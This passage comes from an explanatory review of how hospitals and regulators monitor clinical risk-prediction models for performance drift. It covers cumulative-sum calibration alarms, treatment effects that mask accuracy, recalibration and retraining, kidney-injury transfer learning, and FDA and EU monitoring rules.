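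Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead update a running total after each patient. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The method is a version of the cumulative-sum alarm used on the coughs, but it adds up prediction errors instead of changes in the inputs. In its simplest form, the statistic is

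$$C_t=\max_{s\le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(y_i-p_i)\right|$$

where y is 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability. For a calibrated model, the differences cancel out over time. The maximum covers every possible starting point s, because nobody knows when a change began.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 have the outcome, as expected. The true risk then doubles while the model still predicts 10%, and 20 of the next 100 patients have the outcome. Across all 1,100 patients, there are 120 outcomes against 110 expected, an excess of only 9%. Counting only the 100 patients after the change gives 20 outcomes against 10 expected, an excess of 100%.

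To set the alarm's limit, the researchers simulate many sequences of outcomes, assuming that the model is still right. They choose a limit that only 10% of the sequences cross at any time during monitoring. This keeps false alarms from building up over repeated tests. In the simulations, however, false alarms were too common when the researchers had only a small initial sample to estimate the model's normal behaviour.

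Regular retraining can delay the alarm or keep it from sounding. In simulations, it delayed the alarm by a median of 80 patients when the change was large. For small changes, the alarm sounded in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already restored the calibration. Feng and colleagues also applied the method to surgical records, using a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic when the calculator was left unchanged, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

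### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, outcomes become a misleading guide to its accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose risk of deteriorating is 40% and leaves 400 unflagged whose risk is 10%. Without treatment, 40 patients in each group would deteriorate. If doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent three-quarters of the deteriorations in that group, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, which is the same 10% rate as in the unflagged group.

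| | No response to flags | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 20% |

Suppose a model has helped prevent 30 events, but flagged patients now deteriorate no more often than the others, so it appears useless. A new model trained on these outcomes would learn that such patients have a 10% risk and stop flagging them, and 30 such events could happen again.

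Hospitals could monitor only untreated patients, but this distorts measures such as AUROC because most untreated patients have low scores. Feng and colleagues show that a hospital can still monitor calibration, by comparing patients who had the same predicted risk, if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it. The second is that any bias from doctors choosing treatment based on unrecorded factors stays constant over time.

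The second condition could fail just as the model's accuracy falls, because a doctor who suspects that the model has become unreliable may start relying more on her own judgement, which changes the bias. In the simulation of this case, the alarm's chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%.

Monitoring also becomes harder when doctors trust the model too much. If they treat nearly everybody with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain. In the simulations, this substantially delayed the detection of changes that mainly affected high-risk patients. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding the model's recommendation for some patients, where that is ethical. A silent run, like the one for Michigan's infection model, avoids the problem but doesn't benefit patients while it lasts.

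Treatment decisions can also hide outcomes completely. After a cardiac arrest, for example, they may prevent anyone from finding out whether a patient would have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes (2026)*, models that did about equally well on patients with known outcomes predicted substantially different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were unknown. The study used experts' estimates in place of the missing outcomes, and those estimates may be wrong.

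Laboratory outcomes have a milder version of the same gap, because a hospital learns a patient's troponin level only if a doctor orders the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution (2026)* used intensive care records from several hospitals and found that when selective testing and covariate shift both occur, correcting for only one can misrepresent a model's performance.

### Responses, from cheapest to most drastic

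Before changing a model, a hospital needs to find out what caused the alarm. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One estimated the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136, so precision fell from about 5% to 0.7%. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group the figure was still 22, so the model's performance there had hardly changed.

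The other model predicted readmission. In the last year of monitoring, readmissions may have fallen relative to the number predicted. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean either worse calibration or better care.

If the fault is in the data feed, repairing the feed is the easiest response and requires no new outcome data. For example, a hospital might restore a missing medication history or map a new laboratory code to the old one. Retraining on faulty data would only build the fault into the model.

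Moving the threshold is the next cheapest. It can restore the balance between missed cases and false alarms when scores have drifted up or down, but the probabilities remain wrong. Recalibration corrects them too. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

$$\text{logit}(p_{new})=a+b\,\text{logit}(p_{old})$$

With b fixed at 1, this has the same form as the correction for prior shift. A b below 1 makes exaggerated predictions less extreme. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.71, which was the slope for one of the ageing live systems in the previous section, a prediction of 90% becomes 83% and a prediction of 10% becomes 17%. As long as b is positive, the order of patients and the AUROC stay the same.

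Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs far more outcomes and another round of testing. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy (2025)* warns that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay.

The last resort is to withdraw the model, at least temporarily. A hospital that bought its model from a company may have to do this early, because the licence may forbid recalibration or retraining. Davis and colleagues want model owners to relax such licence restrictions and publish their maintenance plans.

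### Combining old and new kidney-injury models

When recent outcomes are scarce, a retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the benefits of both the old model and the retrained one. They used records of 141,696 hospital patients in Kansas from 2010 to 2017 to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its incidence fell from 16.9% to 12.8% over that period.

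In one study, researchers trained a first model on data from 2010 and 2011. For each later year, they updated that model with the new data and trained a second model on the new data alone. A logistic regression then combined the two models' predictions, with weights fitted to the new data. If the old patterns no longer held, it could give more weight to the second model.

A model trained only on the new year's data had an AUROC up to 0.051 higher than the unchanged 2010–11 model, and the advantage tended to increase each year. But when the researchers retrained on only a quarter of the new data to predict kidney injury of any severity, the unchanged model did better from 2012 to 2014. For the most severe injuries, of which there were only about 170 to 240 a year, the unchanged model did better in those years even when they retrained on half the new data.

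The combined model did best overall. With a quarter of the new data, its AUROC for any kidney injury was on average 0.03 higher than the retrained model's and 0.02 higher than the unchanged model's. With all the new data, the paper gives gains of 0.04 over the retrained model and 0.02 over the unchanged one. Those two figures cannot both be right, because the paper also reports that the retrained model beat the unchanged one in all six years, so the gain over the retrained model should be smaller.

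The test was also easier than live use because Zhang and colleagues took their training and test patients from the same year. A hospital would have to train on past patients and predict for later ones. They measured only AUROC and did not compare the method with recalibration, so the study does not show whether this simpler repair would have been enough.

### What regulators require

Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The agency has asked for advice on monitoring but has not yet issued specific rules on drift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought examples of how hospitals and manufacturers measure performance in live use, what triggers a closer check and how they respond to a decline. The request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, is neither draft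 nor final guidance.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and its announcement lists monitoring after release among the topics (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this paper, too, sets no requirements, but raises the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product. This would matter for AI scribes whose vendors update their models. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange would be safe only if monitoring could detect a decline in performance quickly, which is difficult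 when outcomes arrive late or treatment has altered them.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). In October 2026, the FDA included guidance on AI in its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

European law is more explicit. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep gathering evidence on how each device performs for as long as it is in use. The AI Act of 2024 also requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor them, and hospitals must monitor them according to the maker's instructions. The AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in late 2026.
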